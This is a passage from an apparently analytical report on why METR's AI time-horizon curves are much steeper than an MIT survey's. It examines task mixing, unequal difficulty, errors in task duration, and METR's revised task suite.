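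The two studies weakly suggest that reviewers are harder on longer work. The original human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average in the first study and about 17 in the second. None of the four passing submissions in the first study was acceptable, compared with roughly half in the second. But the studies also differ in their projects, models and reviewers, and four submissions are too few to support a conclusion.

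Stricter review can't turn a curve like METR's into one like MIT's, because it removes successes, and the MIT curve differs mainly in having more successes on long tasks. Judgement could make that change only if it were more lenient than a rule, as when workers accept answers whose flaws a test would have exposed. METR's studies don't show this happening on a large scale. When maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests, METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution for only one of 27 problems.

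### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues' messiness ratings are also relevant, although a program scored every task. After accounting for task length, they found that each additional sign of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower.

Near a success rate of 50%, eight percentage points equal about 0.32 in log-odds. On a curve with METR's average slope, one extra sign lowers success about as much as making the task 1.4 times as long. By this measure, a task with nine signs, one more than any task in METR's collection has, is as hard as an average METR task that takes people more than eight times as long (own arithmetic).

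Messiness also affects the slope, because METR's longer tasks tend to be messier. For example, if each tenfold increase in duration added one sign of messiness, that alone would contribute about −0.32 to the slope (own arithmetic). Part of the steepness of METR's curve may come from its messiest tasks, which conflicts with the idea that the curve is steep simply because the tasks are well defined.

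Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into those shorter and longer than an hour, and then into messier and cleaner ones. The models did worse on the messier tasks, but their success did not rise noticeably more slowly on these than on the cleaner ones. The comparison covers only a limited range of messiness, because a program could score even the messiest tasks in the collection.

### Training on checkable tasks

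Progress may be faster on deterministic tasks because they suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This requires a quick and reliable way to score huge numbers of attempts. Code can be scored with tests and mathematics problems against known answers, but a training programme for factory supervisors can't be scored this way.

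In a discussion of the limits of its time horizons, METR argues that any task a program can grade can become a training exercise, and that AI developers train extensively on such exercises. To keep automatically graded tasks from exaggerating real-world ability, an evaluator would have to build more realistic exercises than the developers have, which METR considers hard.

Several observations fit the argument. Log-odds rose 2.5 to 5 times as fast on METR's tasks as on MIT's. Growth on METR's tasks also seemed to speed up in 2024, when the first prominent models trained heavily in this way appeared. And models improved somewhat less when METR's maintainers judged their work than when tests scored it. But none of these observations isolates the effect of training, because the METR and MIT studies differ in much more than scoring, many other things changed in 2024, and the maintainers' result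 depends on which models METR includes.

Other results suggest that progress spreads to work that a program can't easily check. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, METR found little improvement in the share of changes that maintainers would accept. But on many problems where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, the only fault left in Claude Opus 4's solutions was poor code quality. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. In the earlier study, METR also saw agents make partial progress on documentation and other softer goals. METR thinks these skills may improve at a similar pace and simply lag behind.

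The MIT survey supports the same conclusion. Mertens and colleagues compared newer and older models within each job family and found similar gains in most of them. If training on checkable work mainly helped with similar work, computing jobs should have improved more than the others. This evidence is limited because workers judged a short written answer even when the job was programming.

Developers may also be able to train on work that has no fixed answer by having a language model grade it. In GDPval, the automated grader built by Patwardhan and colleagues agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, a language model also agreed with human experts about as well as they agreed with one another. But in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, the model's scores were higher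 than the human ones and agreed with them less often than chance would predict, with kappas of −0.21 and −0.40. Training on such scores would teach a model to produce work that an unreliable grader rates highly.

It is also unclear whether AI improves faster on checkable tasks or was already better at them. METR expects its benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, partly because tasks that are easy to score are easy to train on. Since almost all of its data come from benchmarks, METR can't tell whether performance on real tasks lags by a constant factor or falls further behind each year.

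Even if training does make performance improve faster on checkable tasks, that would explain a difference in growth rates more readily than a difference in slopes. Training would steepen the curve only if it raised the log-odds of success more on short tasks than on long ones. METR found similar slopes for weaker and stronger systems, including models from before and after this kind of training became common, so its results show no sign of this effect.

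## What happens when unlike tasks share one curve

METR fits one curve to tasks as different as picking out a file name and training a language model, and Mertens and colleagues fit one to the written work of cooks, lawyers and engineers. A pooled slope can be steeper or flatter than the slope for any single kind of task, so part of the difference between the two studies' slopes could come from pooling alone.

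### Mixing can make a curve steeper

Suppose a test set contains two types of task. An AI system succeeds at 90% of type A tasks and 30% of type B tasks at every length, so each type has a flat curve. But most of the short tasks are type A, and most of the long ones are type B.

| | 10-minute tasks | 10-hour tasks | Slope per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of type A | 80% | 20% | |
| Success on type A | 90% | 90% | 0 |
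| Success on type B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Success on all tasks | 78% | 42% | −0.9 |

The pooled log-odds fall from 1.27 at ten minutes to −0.32 at ten hours. Ten hours is 60 times as long as ten minutes, or 1.78 tenfold steps, so the slope is −0.9 per tenfold increase in length (own arithmetic). The system has trouble with type B tasks, and a ten-minute task of that type is as hard for it as a ten-hour one. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude instead that it has trouble with long tasks.

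If the shares were reversed, the pooled curve would rise with a slope of +0.9. The effect also depends on how far apart the types are. If every ten-minute task were type A and every ten-hour task were type B, the slope would still be only −1.7 (own arithmetic).

METR's suite has some of the features that produce this effect. Its shortest tasks come from a different source than the rest, and its longer tasks tend to be messier. It also has few tasks in some ranges of duration. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique from December 2025, counted only 14 that take people between one and four hours. If tasks differed as much as types A and B, changing four of those 14 from B to A would raise the success rate in that range by 17 percentage points (own arithmetic). The critique adds that the topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training on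 them, perhaps without meaning to.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also notes that the trend in horizons is "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

Mixing task types is unlikely to fully explain METR's steep slope, though. METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, or five tenfold steps. If success within each type did not change with duration, a slope of −2.0 over that range would require the suite to shift from a type with 99.3% success at the short end to one with 0.7% at the long end (own arithmetic). Types that split this way would be little more than labels for difficulty that rises with duration.

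### Mixing can make a curve flatter

Now suppose both types of task have METR's average slope of −2.0, but the system's 50% horizon is six minutes on the harder type and ten hours on the easier one. Suppose also that the tasks at every duration are split evenly between the two types.

| | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | Slope per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder type | 50% | 12% | 2% | −2.0 |
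| Easier type | 98% | 88% | 50% | −2.0 |
| All tasks | 74% | 50% | 26% | −1.05 |

The pooled slope is about half as steep as the slope within each type. On one-hour tasks, the system nearly always succeeds at the easier type and nearly always fails at the harder one, so making the tasks somewhat longer or shorter changes few results.

Statisticians have a simple approximation for this effect. If tasks of the same duration differ in difficulty, and the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s in log-odds, then

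pooled slope ≈ within-type slope / √( 1 + 0.35 × s² )

*Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) gives this formula, with a constant that works out to 0.346, and credits it to a 2002 textbook by Diggle and colleagues. Survey statisticians use it to convert a coefficient that holds within each group into one for the whole population.

The curve can flatten even when the mix is even. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) examines experiments that assign treatment by chance, so other influences on the outcome should be equally common in both groups. Leaving one of these influences out of a logistic regression still biases the estimated treatment effect. In the paper's simulations, the bias was smaller when the success rate was further from 50%.

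### How unequal would the tasks have to be?

Solving the formula for s gives the value that would flatten a steeper slope to the MIT slope of −0.27. The table lists this value (own arithmetic) for METR's average slope and for the −1.08 that Mertens and colleagues obtained from METR's data.

| Slope for tasks of equal difficulty | s needed to reach −0.27 | Share of tasks with success above 95% or below 5% |
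|---|---|---|
| −1.08 | 6.6 | 67% |
| −2.0 | 12.5 | 82% |

The approximation is slightly off for differences this large, but exact averaging gives 6.1 and 11.7, which are hardly more plausible. In either row, a task one standard deviation harder than average would be as hard as an average task that is more than a million times as long.

The MIT study's published standard errors allow a rough estimate of the real s. Each worker rated five answers to the same scenario. If scenarios differed greatly in difficulty, or workers in strictness, the five ratings would usually agree, and the survey would contain much less information than its 60,845 ratings suggest. The standard error of the slope would be about 0.0127 if all the ratings were independent, but Mertens and colleagues report 0.017 after allowing for correlation between ratings from the same participant.

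Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives 1.8. With groups of five, that implies a correlation of about 0.2 between two ratings of the same scenario, which corresponds to a spread, s, of about 1.1. Because the published standard error is rounded, s could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.3. A spread of 1.1 flattens a curve by a factor of 1.2, so the MIT slope would be about −0.32 if all scenarios were equally hard and all workers equally strict (own arithmetic).

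That correction is far too small to close the gap. But the estimate covers only what the five answers to a scenario have in common. It misses cases where a scenario confuses only one model or a worker misjudges a single answer, because these don't affect the other four ratings. Noise that affects each answer separately could still flatten the curve, as in the account of dependent steps.

### Different AI systems on one curve

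Pooling strong and weak AI systems has the same effect as pooling easy and hard tasks. In that case, s in the formula is the spread of the systems' log-odds of success at a given duration.

The spread between models is small in the MIT survey. Mertens and colleagues found that on one-hour tasks, models with more than 100 billion parameters lead smaller ones by about 0.37 in log-odds, and models from 2025 lead earlier ones by about the same amount (both converted from their regressions). Even if the 41 models' log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.5, pooling the models would flatten the slope by only 4%. This fits the earlier result that letting each model's curve have its own height hardly changes the slope.

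METR's systems are much further apart. Suppose they all had a slope of −2.0, with horizons spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a thousandfold range. A single curve through all of them would have a slope of about −1.2 at the 50% point (own arithmetic). That is close to −1.08, which may be a pooled slope too. Comparing the two studies' pooled curves therefore understates how much their individual systems' curves differ.

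### Job families and occupations

The MIT survey also combines 22 job families. The table shows nine of them, with standard errors in brackets.

| Job family | Average duration | Success rate | Slope per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 2.9 hours | 65.5% | −0.39 (0.11) |
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 hours | 55.1% | −0.34 (0.08) |
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 hours | 55.6% | −0.29 (0.06) |
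| Management | 16.8 hours | 56.0% | −0.28 (0.06) |
| Business and financial operations | 13.7 hours | 55.6% | −0.18 (0.06) |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 hours | 63.9% | −0.14 (0.07) |
| Transportation | 1.4 hours | 66.0% | −0.10 (0.14) |
| Healthcare practitioners | 3.8 hours | 64.9% | −0.06 (0.07) |
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 49.8% | 0.07 (0.20) |

Families with long tasks tend to have lower success rates, as in the example with types A and B. A line through the averages of all 22 families has a slope of about −0.5. The slopes within families average only −0.18, weighted by the number of ratings (own calculation). The pooled slope of −0.27 lies between the two because it combines both comparisons. Some of the decline in the MIT curve therefore occurs because long tasks come disproportionately from engineers, programmers and managers, whose written work AI handles less well at any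 length.

Mertens and colleagues also gave each occupation its own curve height, so that long tasks were compared only with shorter tasks in the same occupation. This changed the slope from −0.24, with controls for the raters alone, to −0.17. It stayed at −0.17 when they also controlled for the AI model. On this evidence, nearly 30% of the slope comes from the mix of occupations.

Comparing logistic slopes with and without controls can be misleading, however, because the controls also undo some of the flattening caused by averaging over groups. *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* (Karlson, Popham and Holm, 2021) illustrates this with 1,000 invented cases in two groups. A certain condition multiplies the odds of success by 2.67 within each group, but by only 2.30 in the pooled data. With the same mix of groups in both conditions, the pooled figure would have been only 1.76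 (own arithmetic from the paper's table). The uneven mix therefore made up for nearly two-thirds of the loss in log-odds caused by averaging, although the drop from 2.67 to 2.30 might suggest that it hid part of the effect. By the measure the paper proposes, the mix accounts for 32% of the pooled effect, even though controlling for it makes the coefficient larger.

In the MIT data, this complication hardly matters. The success rates of the 22 families have a standard deviation of only 0.19 in log-odds, which would flatten the slope by less than 1%. Even a standard deviation of 0.5 would flatten it by 4% (own arithmetic). Errors in the reported durations are a more serious concern. Comparing tasks within an occupation discards much of the real variation in duration but keeps the errors, which could also flatten the slope. The share due to the mix of occupations may then be smaller than 30%.

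Mertens and colleagues write that the slopes "differ sharply across job families". The estimates cover a wide range, but 11 of the 22 are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the highest, 0.21 for farming, fishing and forestry, is based on 175 ratings. A standard test of whether the estimates vary more than their standard errors would predict gives a value of about 29. If all families had the same true slope, the value would average 21 and would be 29 or more about one time in nine (own arithmetic from rounded figures). Some differences, such as the one between computing and healthcare, are probably real, but the data don't support a detailed ranking.

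The slope for computer and mathematical work has a 95% interval from about −0.41 to −0.17, which is evidence against subject matter alone explaining the gap. If computing work had a steep curve in any kind of test, it should have one here too, and these tasks are among the longest in the survey. The explanation has to involve what the AI system must do in each test, how evaluators judge the result, or how they measure duration. A narrower difference in subject is still possible, because the family includes many kinds of work that METR doesn't test.

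Adjusting for occupation also moves the MIT slope further from METR's. The adjusted slope, −0.17, is about a twelfth of METR's average, while the unadjusted slope is about a seventh.

### Unequal difficulty among METR's tasks

METR's standard curve treats all tasks of the same duration as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in an analysis of METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They compared their analysis with a version of METR's method that gives every system the same slope, which METR had tried earlier in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

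Their first model keeps the shared slope but replaces the straight line with a flexible curve f that can only rise with duration. It converts human time into difficulty for AI, in the same way for every system. The second model also lets tasks of equal duration differ:

difficulty = f( log2 duration ) + family effect + task effect

log-odds of success = ability − β × difficulty

METR's suite has 79 families, or groups of related tasks. The family effect makes all tasks in a family harder or easier, while the task effect applies to one task alone. The spread of both effects can change with task duration. Each AI system has its own ability, but all systems share the same β. Nguyen and Fithian calculate the success rate at a given duration by averaging over all the difficulties that a task of that length could have.

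Education researchers use item response theory to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Applied to AI systems, the method counts a task as hard if systems that do well on other tasks fail it, regardless of the task's length. Researchers can then check how closely difficulty follows length.

The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes is a feature of f. At METR's average slope, the log-odds of success would fall by about 2.4 over that range (own arithmetic). A system's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

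The cause of the flat stretch is unclear. In METR's original suite, all tasks of this length came from HCAST, its collection of longer technical tasks, so a change of source can't explain it. The 30-minute tasks may be of kinds that suit AI systems, which would be another effect of mixing unlike tasks, or tasks in this range may be about equally hard for AI. Either way, a single straight line averages over flat and steep parts. If the whole decline that METR's average slope implies between one second and 30 hours occurred outside the flat stretch, the slope outside it would be about −2.6 (own arithmetic).

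Repeated attempts give more direct evidence that tasks of equal length differ. Suppose a system succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks and tries each task three times. If it has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, all three attempts will have the same result on about 25% of the tasks. If it always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the other half, all three will have the same result on every task. An ordinary capability curve would show a 50% success rate in both cases.

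METR's data are closer to the second case: 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were unanimous, compared with the expected 60%. Differences in overall difficulty don't fully explain this. Nguyen and Fithian also had to let attempts by the same system at the same task resemble each other, because one number per task and one per system don't fully describe how a particular system does on a particular task. Some tasks are evidently hard for one system and easy for another of similar ability.

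To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. Keeping each family in a single group prevents a model from predicting a task well only because it was fitted to a similar one. Both of their models did better than the shared-slope version on all 12 combinations of four accuracy measures and three ways of weighting the tasks, though for most individual systems the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

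Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, all three models gave almost the same curve. The flat stretch therefore matters mainly for how to interpret the progress of GPT-4-era systems. It is no reason to think that the steep curves of newer systems result from forcing a straight line on the data.

METR's horizons also remain useful as a measure of general ability. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their second model's ability estimates to fit METR's published horizons and found the two series almost identical (R² = 0.996). The published horizons are closer to these estimates than to the same model's time horizons. METR's method may therefore rank systems well even where its figures in minutes and hours are less accurate.

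Despite the unequal difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian conclude that duration predicts difficulty well across METR's tasks. They judge this against a reference line on which duration would explain half of the variation in difficulty. In the MIT data, by our own calculation, duration explains only about 3% of the variation that the five ratings of a scenario share. The comparison is rough, because METR's tasks cover a wider range of durations and the shared variation in the MIT data includes differences in how strictly workers rate.

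### A typical task and a random one

Jonas Moss points out in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that "80% success on one-hour tasks" has two possible meanings. It can mean that a system has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty, or that it completes 80% of randomly chosen one-hour tasks. Someone who hands an AI system whatever work comes up needs the second figure.

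If a system has a 50% chance of success on a typical task, its average success rate across random tasks is also 50%, because unusually hard tasks lower the average as much as unusually easy ones raise it. If its chance on a typical task is 80%, its average is lower, because it can gain at most 20 percentage points on an easier task but can lose up to 80 on a harder one. For example, if task difficulty has a standard deviation of 2.2 in log-odds, the average is only about 70% (own arithmetic).

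Moss used another item response model to estimate from METR's data how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

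In the comments on the post, Kwa, first author on METR's original study, replied that METR's method comes closer to the random-task meaning. METR fits its curve using every attempt at every one-hour task, including the unusually hard ones, so the curve already reflects the spread in difficulty. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figure describes a typical task, but doubted that it matches the random-task meaning either. A statistician who works with METR reported that his own similar model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems.

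Kwa seems right about what the curve represents. Suppose METR's average slope of −2.0 describes random tasks and Moss's factor of 4.7 describes the spread in difficulty. By the formula above, the slope for tasks of equal difficulty would be −3.3, and s would be 2.2. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 22 minutes for a typical task and 12 minutes for a random one (own arithmetic). The 22-minute figure agrees with Moss's, and the 12-minute figure is close to METR's and far above 0.8 minutes. Moss's model also allows tasks to differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones, which may explain part of the difference.

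Unequal difficulty therefore flattens METR's curve too, and probably by more than it flattens MIT's. Kwa likewise expected in his reply that METR's slopes would become steeper if researchers could account for differences in difficulty and for noise in the human times. Adjusting both studies for unequal difficulty would change METR's slope from −2.0 to about −3.3 and MIT's from −0.27 to about −0.32. METR's would then be about ten times as steep as MIT's, instead of seven (own arithmetic). The METR adjustment is probably too large, because Moss estimated the spread in difficulty as if the published human times were exact, which counts errors in those times as differences in difficulty.

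## How errors in task duration flatten the curve

Both studies plot success against human time, but their durations are inexact, and random errors in duration flatten a capability curve. These errors could matter far more in the MIT survey than in METR's data, because the MIT durations are workers' estimates and cover a much narrower range.

### Where the durations come from

METR measures a task's duration by paying people to do it. The testers had about five years' relevant experience on average, according to Kwa and colleagues. METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other testers' times. A task's duration is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian say that each task typically has about four attempts.

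METR assigns some task durations instead of measuring them. The research-engineering problems all count as eight hours, because testers had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could. If a task has too few successful attempts, METR uses an expert's estimate, based on things like informal trial runs and the times for similar tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR uses these estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in the revised suite. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR has measured human times for only five and estimated the other 26.

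In the MIT survey, the worker who rated the five answers to a scenario also estimated how long the task would take a person, but nobody actually did the tasks. Mertens and colleagues discarded participants whose estimates were implausible, but they didn't compare the remaining estimates with timed work.

Most workers gave their estimate after reading the AI answers, which could have influenced it. A worker who has just read five poor answers may decide that the task is harder than it looked. The effect seems small, since the slope is −0.270 with estimates made afterwards and −0.262 with estimates made beforehand. The second figure is puzzling because it covers all 60,845 ratings, while according to the paper's description of the survey, only a pilot group, 0.6% of the data, gave an estimate beforehand. If every worker did give two estimates, the differences between them would provide a first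 indication of how noisy the durations are.

### The scenario or the whole job?

Many workers in the survey were probably thinking of a larger job than the one in the scenario. A tenth of the durations are 25 hours or more, yet each scenario has about 150 words and each AI answer at most 700. Someone who spent 25 hours on a 700-word answer would write 28 words an hour (own arithmetic). Analysis can take much longer than writing, but the scenario already supplies the facts.

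The paper defines the variable as the time required to complete the "task instance", meaning the scenario, but its examples suggest that workers didn't always read the question that way. In one, a tutor has to outline a 30-minute video call with a student. The reported duration is 30 minutes, the length of the call, although the AI system only had to write the outline. In another, the task is to produce a status presentation of 10 to 12 slides, which a worker estimated would take four hours. A person would spend part of that time making slides, whereas the AI system could only return text.

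For the restaurant bill, by contrast, the five-minute estimate plausibly covers exactly what the AI system had to do. If some workers estimated the time needed to write the answer and others the time needed for the job behind it, the survey's horizontal axis mixes two quantities.

### Why random errors flatten a curve

Suppose half of all tasks really take one hour and the other half ten hours. An AI system succeeds at 73% of the first group and 27% of the second, which gives a slope of −2.0. Now suppose that one in five tasks in each group is reported with the other group's duration. The success rate for reported one-hour tasks falls to 64% because some of them really take ten hours, and the rate for reported ten-hour tasks rises to 36%. The slope shrinks to −1.1 (own arithmetic), even though the AI system is no better at long tasks than before.

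Statisticians call this attenuation. If the errors in log duration are unrelated to the real duration, then approximately

observed slope = real slope × V(real) / V(reported)

V is the variance of log duration. The ratio is the share of the variance in reported log duration that comes from real differences between tasks. When half of the variance comes from errors, the measured slope is half the true slope. In a logistic regression, the curve flattens slightly more, because tasks with the same reported duration differ in difficulty.

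The same error flattens the curve more when the real durations are close together. If METR's tasks were spread evenly over their range, from about a second to 30 hours, errors large enough to remove three-quarters of the slope in the MIT survey would remove only about a sixth of METR's slope (this report's calculation).

### The MIT simulation

Mertens and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether such errors could explain their flat curve. They assumed the real slope was −1.08, the value they had obtained from METR's data, and added random errors of increasing size to the durations in their survey. For each error size, they averaged the slopes from 1,000 runs. The average slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, meaning that half of all durations were at least 5.5 times too long or too short. They call an error this large implausible and conclude that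 errors are unlikely to explain the gap, though they accept that errors may have flattened the curve somewhat.

According to its description, the simulation adds errors to the survey's duration estimates, which treats those estimates as if they were correct. But if workers misjudge durations, the spread of the estimates already includes their errors, and the real durations are closer together than the reported ones.

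The published summary of the data provides a check on this reading. The 10th percentile of duration is 0.5 hours and the 90th is 25 hours, a fiftyfold range, or 1.70 on a base-10 log scale. If log durations follow a bell curve, that range covers 2.56 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.66. For errors to flatten the slope from −1.08 to −0.27, real differences in duration must make up about a quarter of the variance in log duration.

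- If the reported spread is entirely real and the errors come on top, their variance must be about three times that of the reported durations. This gives a standard deviation of 1.15 and a median error of about 6. Including the slight extra flattening in logistic regression lowers it to 5.5, exactly the published figure.
- If the reported spread already includes the errors, they make up three-quarters of its variance. Their standard deviation is then 0.57, and the median error is a factor of 2.4.

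The match with 5.5 is good evidence that the simulation works as described. The table extends the calculation to METR's average slope for single systems. All values in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Real slope | Median error needed on top of the reported spread | Median error needed within the reported spread | Real range of the middle 80% of tasks in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
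| −1.08 | 5.5 times | 2.4 times | 7-fold |
| −2.0 | 10 times | 2.6 times | 4-fold |

A worker could plausibly estimate two hours for a job that takes five, which is off by a factor of 2.5. So the simulation doesn't rule out duration errors as an explanation.

The factor of 2.4 is a large error, since the median error would be only 2.8 even if every task took equally long and the reported differences were pure noise. For errors alone to flatten a slope of −1.08 to −0.27, the true durations of the middle 80% of tasks would have to span only a sevenfold range, for example from one hour to seven, whereas workers reported a fiftyfold range. So narrow a range is hard to believe for whole jobs as different as preparing a restaurant bill and designing a training programme, but it is quite plausible if the real duration is the time needed to write a short answer from the facts provided.

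### How accurate are workers' estimates?

The MIT survey contains no direct answer, but task times differed widely between people on issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the success rates of AI agents fitted the contractors' times better.

Two workers could therefore report very different durations even if both were right about their own speed. If half of the survey's workers answered like maintainers and half like contractors, a 14-fold gap between the groups would create enough error to turn −1.08 into −0.27 (own arithmetic). The actual gap is probably smaller. METR's maintainers were fast largely because they knew the code, but the MIT scenarios give every worker the same information, and all the workers had experience in the occupation.

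The software problems in SWE-bench Verified come with experts' guesses of how long an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code would need. Kwa and colleagues at METR found that these guesses were too low compared with contractors' times, especially for the easiest problems. Underestimating the times for easy problems spreads the problems over too wide a range of times, which flattens the curve and makes the horizons of weaker models too short. Kwa and colleagues suggest this may be why the horizon doubled about every 70 days on these problems, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024.

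Another way to check the MIT durations is to compare averages for whole job families. Random errors largely cancel in an average over hundreds of workers, so if they have hidden a steep slope, the averages should reveal it. In healthcare support, the average task takes 1.3 hours and the success rate is 68%. In architecture and engineering, the average task takes 21.3 hours. If the real slope were −1.08, the success rate there should be about 36% (own arithmetic), but it is 55%. The line through all 22 family averages has a slope of about −0.5, which is less than half as steep.

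The slope of −0.5 is an imperfect correction, because AI may handle some families' work better than others' at any length. Averaging also can't remove errors that a whole family shares, as when most engineers report the time for the full project. Still, this comparison gives no sign that the curve would be as steep as METR's without random errors.

Random errors in task duration may well have hidden a smaller effect. A median error of about a factor of two would be enough to flatten a slope from −0.5 to −0.27. If errors flattened the slope for leading models by the same proportion, the corrected doubling time on the MIT tasks would be about five months instead of 2.7, because duration errors barely change the yearly gain in log-odds (own arithmetic).

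The survey contains the data for a better test. For 5,335 of the official task statements, workers rated two different scenarios. If different workers estimated the two durations, the correlation between the logarithms of those durations would be a rough lower limit on the share of the spread that reflects real differences in duration. A correlation of 0.6, for example, would mean that the slope without random errors would be no steeper than about −0.45 (own arithmetic). The test would still miss errors that both workers share.

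### Errors that are not random

Errors in task duration flatten the curve when overestimates and underestimates are equally likely at every duration. Errors that grow or shrink with duration instead change the distances on the time axis and can bend the curve in either direction.

The 700-word limit in the MIT survey could create this kind of error because it keeps the written answers to similar lengths, while the jobs that workers have in mind range from minutes to weeks. If the jobs run from half an hour to 50 hours, but writing the answers would take a person only half an hour to two hours, a hundredfold range on the chart corresponds to a fourfold range in the AI system's work. Plotting the results against writing time would then change the slope from −0.27 to −0.9 (own arithmetic). The simulation can't detect this effect because it adds only random errors.

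Writing time may not be the right measure either, because someone deciding whether to use AI may care more about how long the whole job takes. But METR's durations describe the work the agent must deliver, so a comparison of slopes should use that definition for both studies. Asking workers to estimate the writing time and the whole-job time separately would show how much they differ.

Units may cause another error. The charts in the MIT paper mark eight hours and one day separately, so they seem to count a day as 24 hours. If workers answered in days or weeks, a 40-hour working week could appear as 168 hours. The paper doesn't say which units they used. Overstating only the long durations would stretch the axis and flatten the curve.

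Workers' inexperience could also flatten the slope if it leads them both to expect a task to take longer and to overlook faults in the answers. There is no sign of this in the survey. If it were happening, controlling for workers' expertise and other characteristics should have made the slope steeper, but the slope became slightly flatter.

METR's task durations have two known biases, and both make its curve steeper. The first comes from counting only successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues expect this to understate the time for long tasks, where testers often failed. If the slower testers fail a task, only the faster testers' times are counted. Some failures had nothing to do with difficulty, though, because the payment scheme gave testers a reason to guess or to give up and move on to another task.

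The second bias is that the durations of short tasks overstate how long the work itself takes. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead is mostly absent from METR's very shortest tasks, because the timer started only after people had read the general instructions.

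Both biases make the range of task times look narrower than it is, which steepens the curve. If tasks listed at ten minutes contain only five minutes of work and tasks listed at ten hours really take 20 hours, correcting both would flatten METR's average slope from −2.0 to about −1.5 (own arithmetic), still more than five times as steep as MIT's. Random errors in METR's times flatten the curve instead, so the net correction would be smaller.

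### The range of durations

METR's suite includes tasks that take only seconds, which almost every recent model completes, while the survey has no tasks that short. If these tasks caused METR's steep curve, the disagreement would largely disappear once both studies covered similar durations.

Mertens and colleagues tested this by removing the shortest tasks from METR's data and fitting the curve again. The slope moved only from −1.08 to −0.99. They also argue that their own curve would look different if their tasks had merely missed its steep part. A logistic curve levels off near 0% and 100%, but their success rates decline almost linearly even among longer tasks.

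The check makes it unlikely that the easiest tasks cause METR's steep slope, but it doesn't give the two studies the same range of task durations. Mertens and colleagues mention the result without stating the cutoff they used. If they removed everything under a minute, the remaining tasks would still run from one minute to 30 hours. That is an 1,800-fold range, compared with 50-fold for the middle 80% of the survey. A closer match would use only METR's tasks between half an hour and 25 hours and fit each AI system separately.

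Such a comparison would probably not bring METR's slope closer to MIT's. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's data, but it ends at 30 minutes, just below the range of most of the survey's tasks. METR's curve should therefore be at least as steep within that range as it is overall.

The range check also takes METR's published times as given, so it doesn't address errors in them. Most of the times for the long tasks are estimates. If the estimators gave longer times to tasks that looked difficult, and AI systems tend to fail those same tasks, part of the curve's steepness at long durations would reflect judgements of difficulty rather than measured time. METR could check this by timing people on some of the 26 long tasks and refitting the curve.

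## What changes when the same method is applied to other task sets

METR's suite and the MIT survey differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the tasks. A better test keeps the method and changes only the tasks, as METR nearly did when it revised its suite in January 2026. Researchers have also applied METR's method to parts of the suite, to other software problems and to fields far from software, such as driving.

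### METR's revised suite

METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or the task was easy to cheat on. It changed the instructions or the human time of another 53 and added 73 from HCAST. About 100 of the 228 tasks in the revised suite are unchanged (own arithmetic), and the number of long tasks more than doubled.

The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the apparent growth in horizons from a little under fivefold a year to sevenfold (own arithmetic), although the AI systems hadn't changed. The table shows the seven systems for which METR lists both horizons.

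| System | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
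| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

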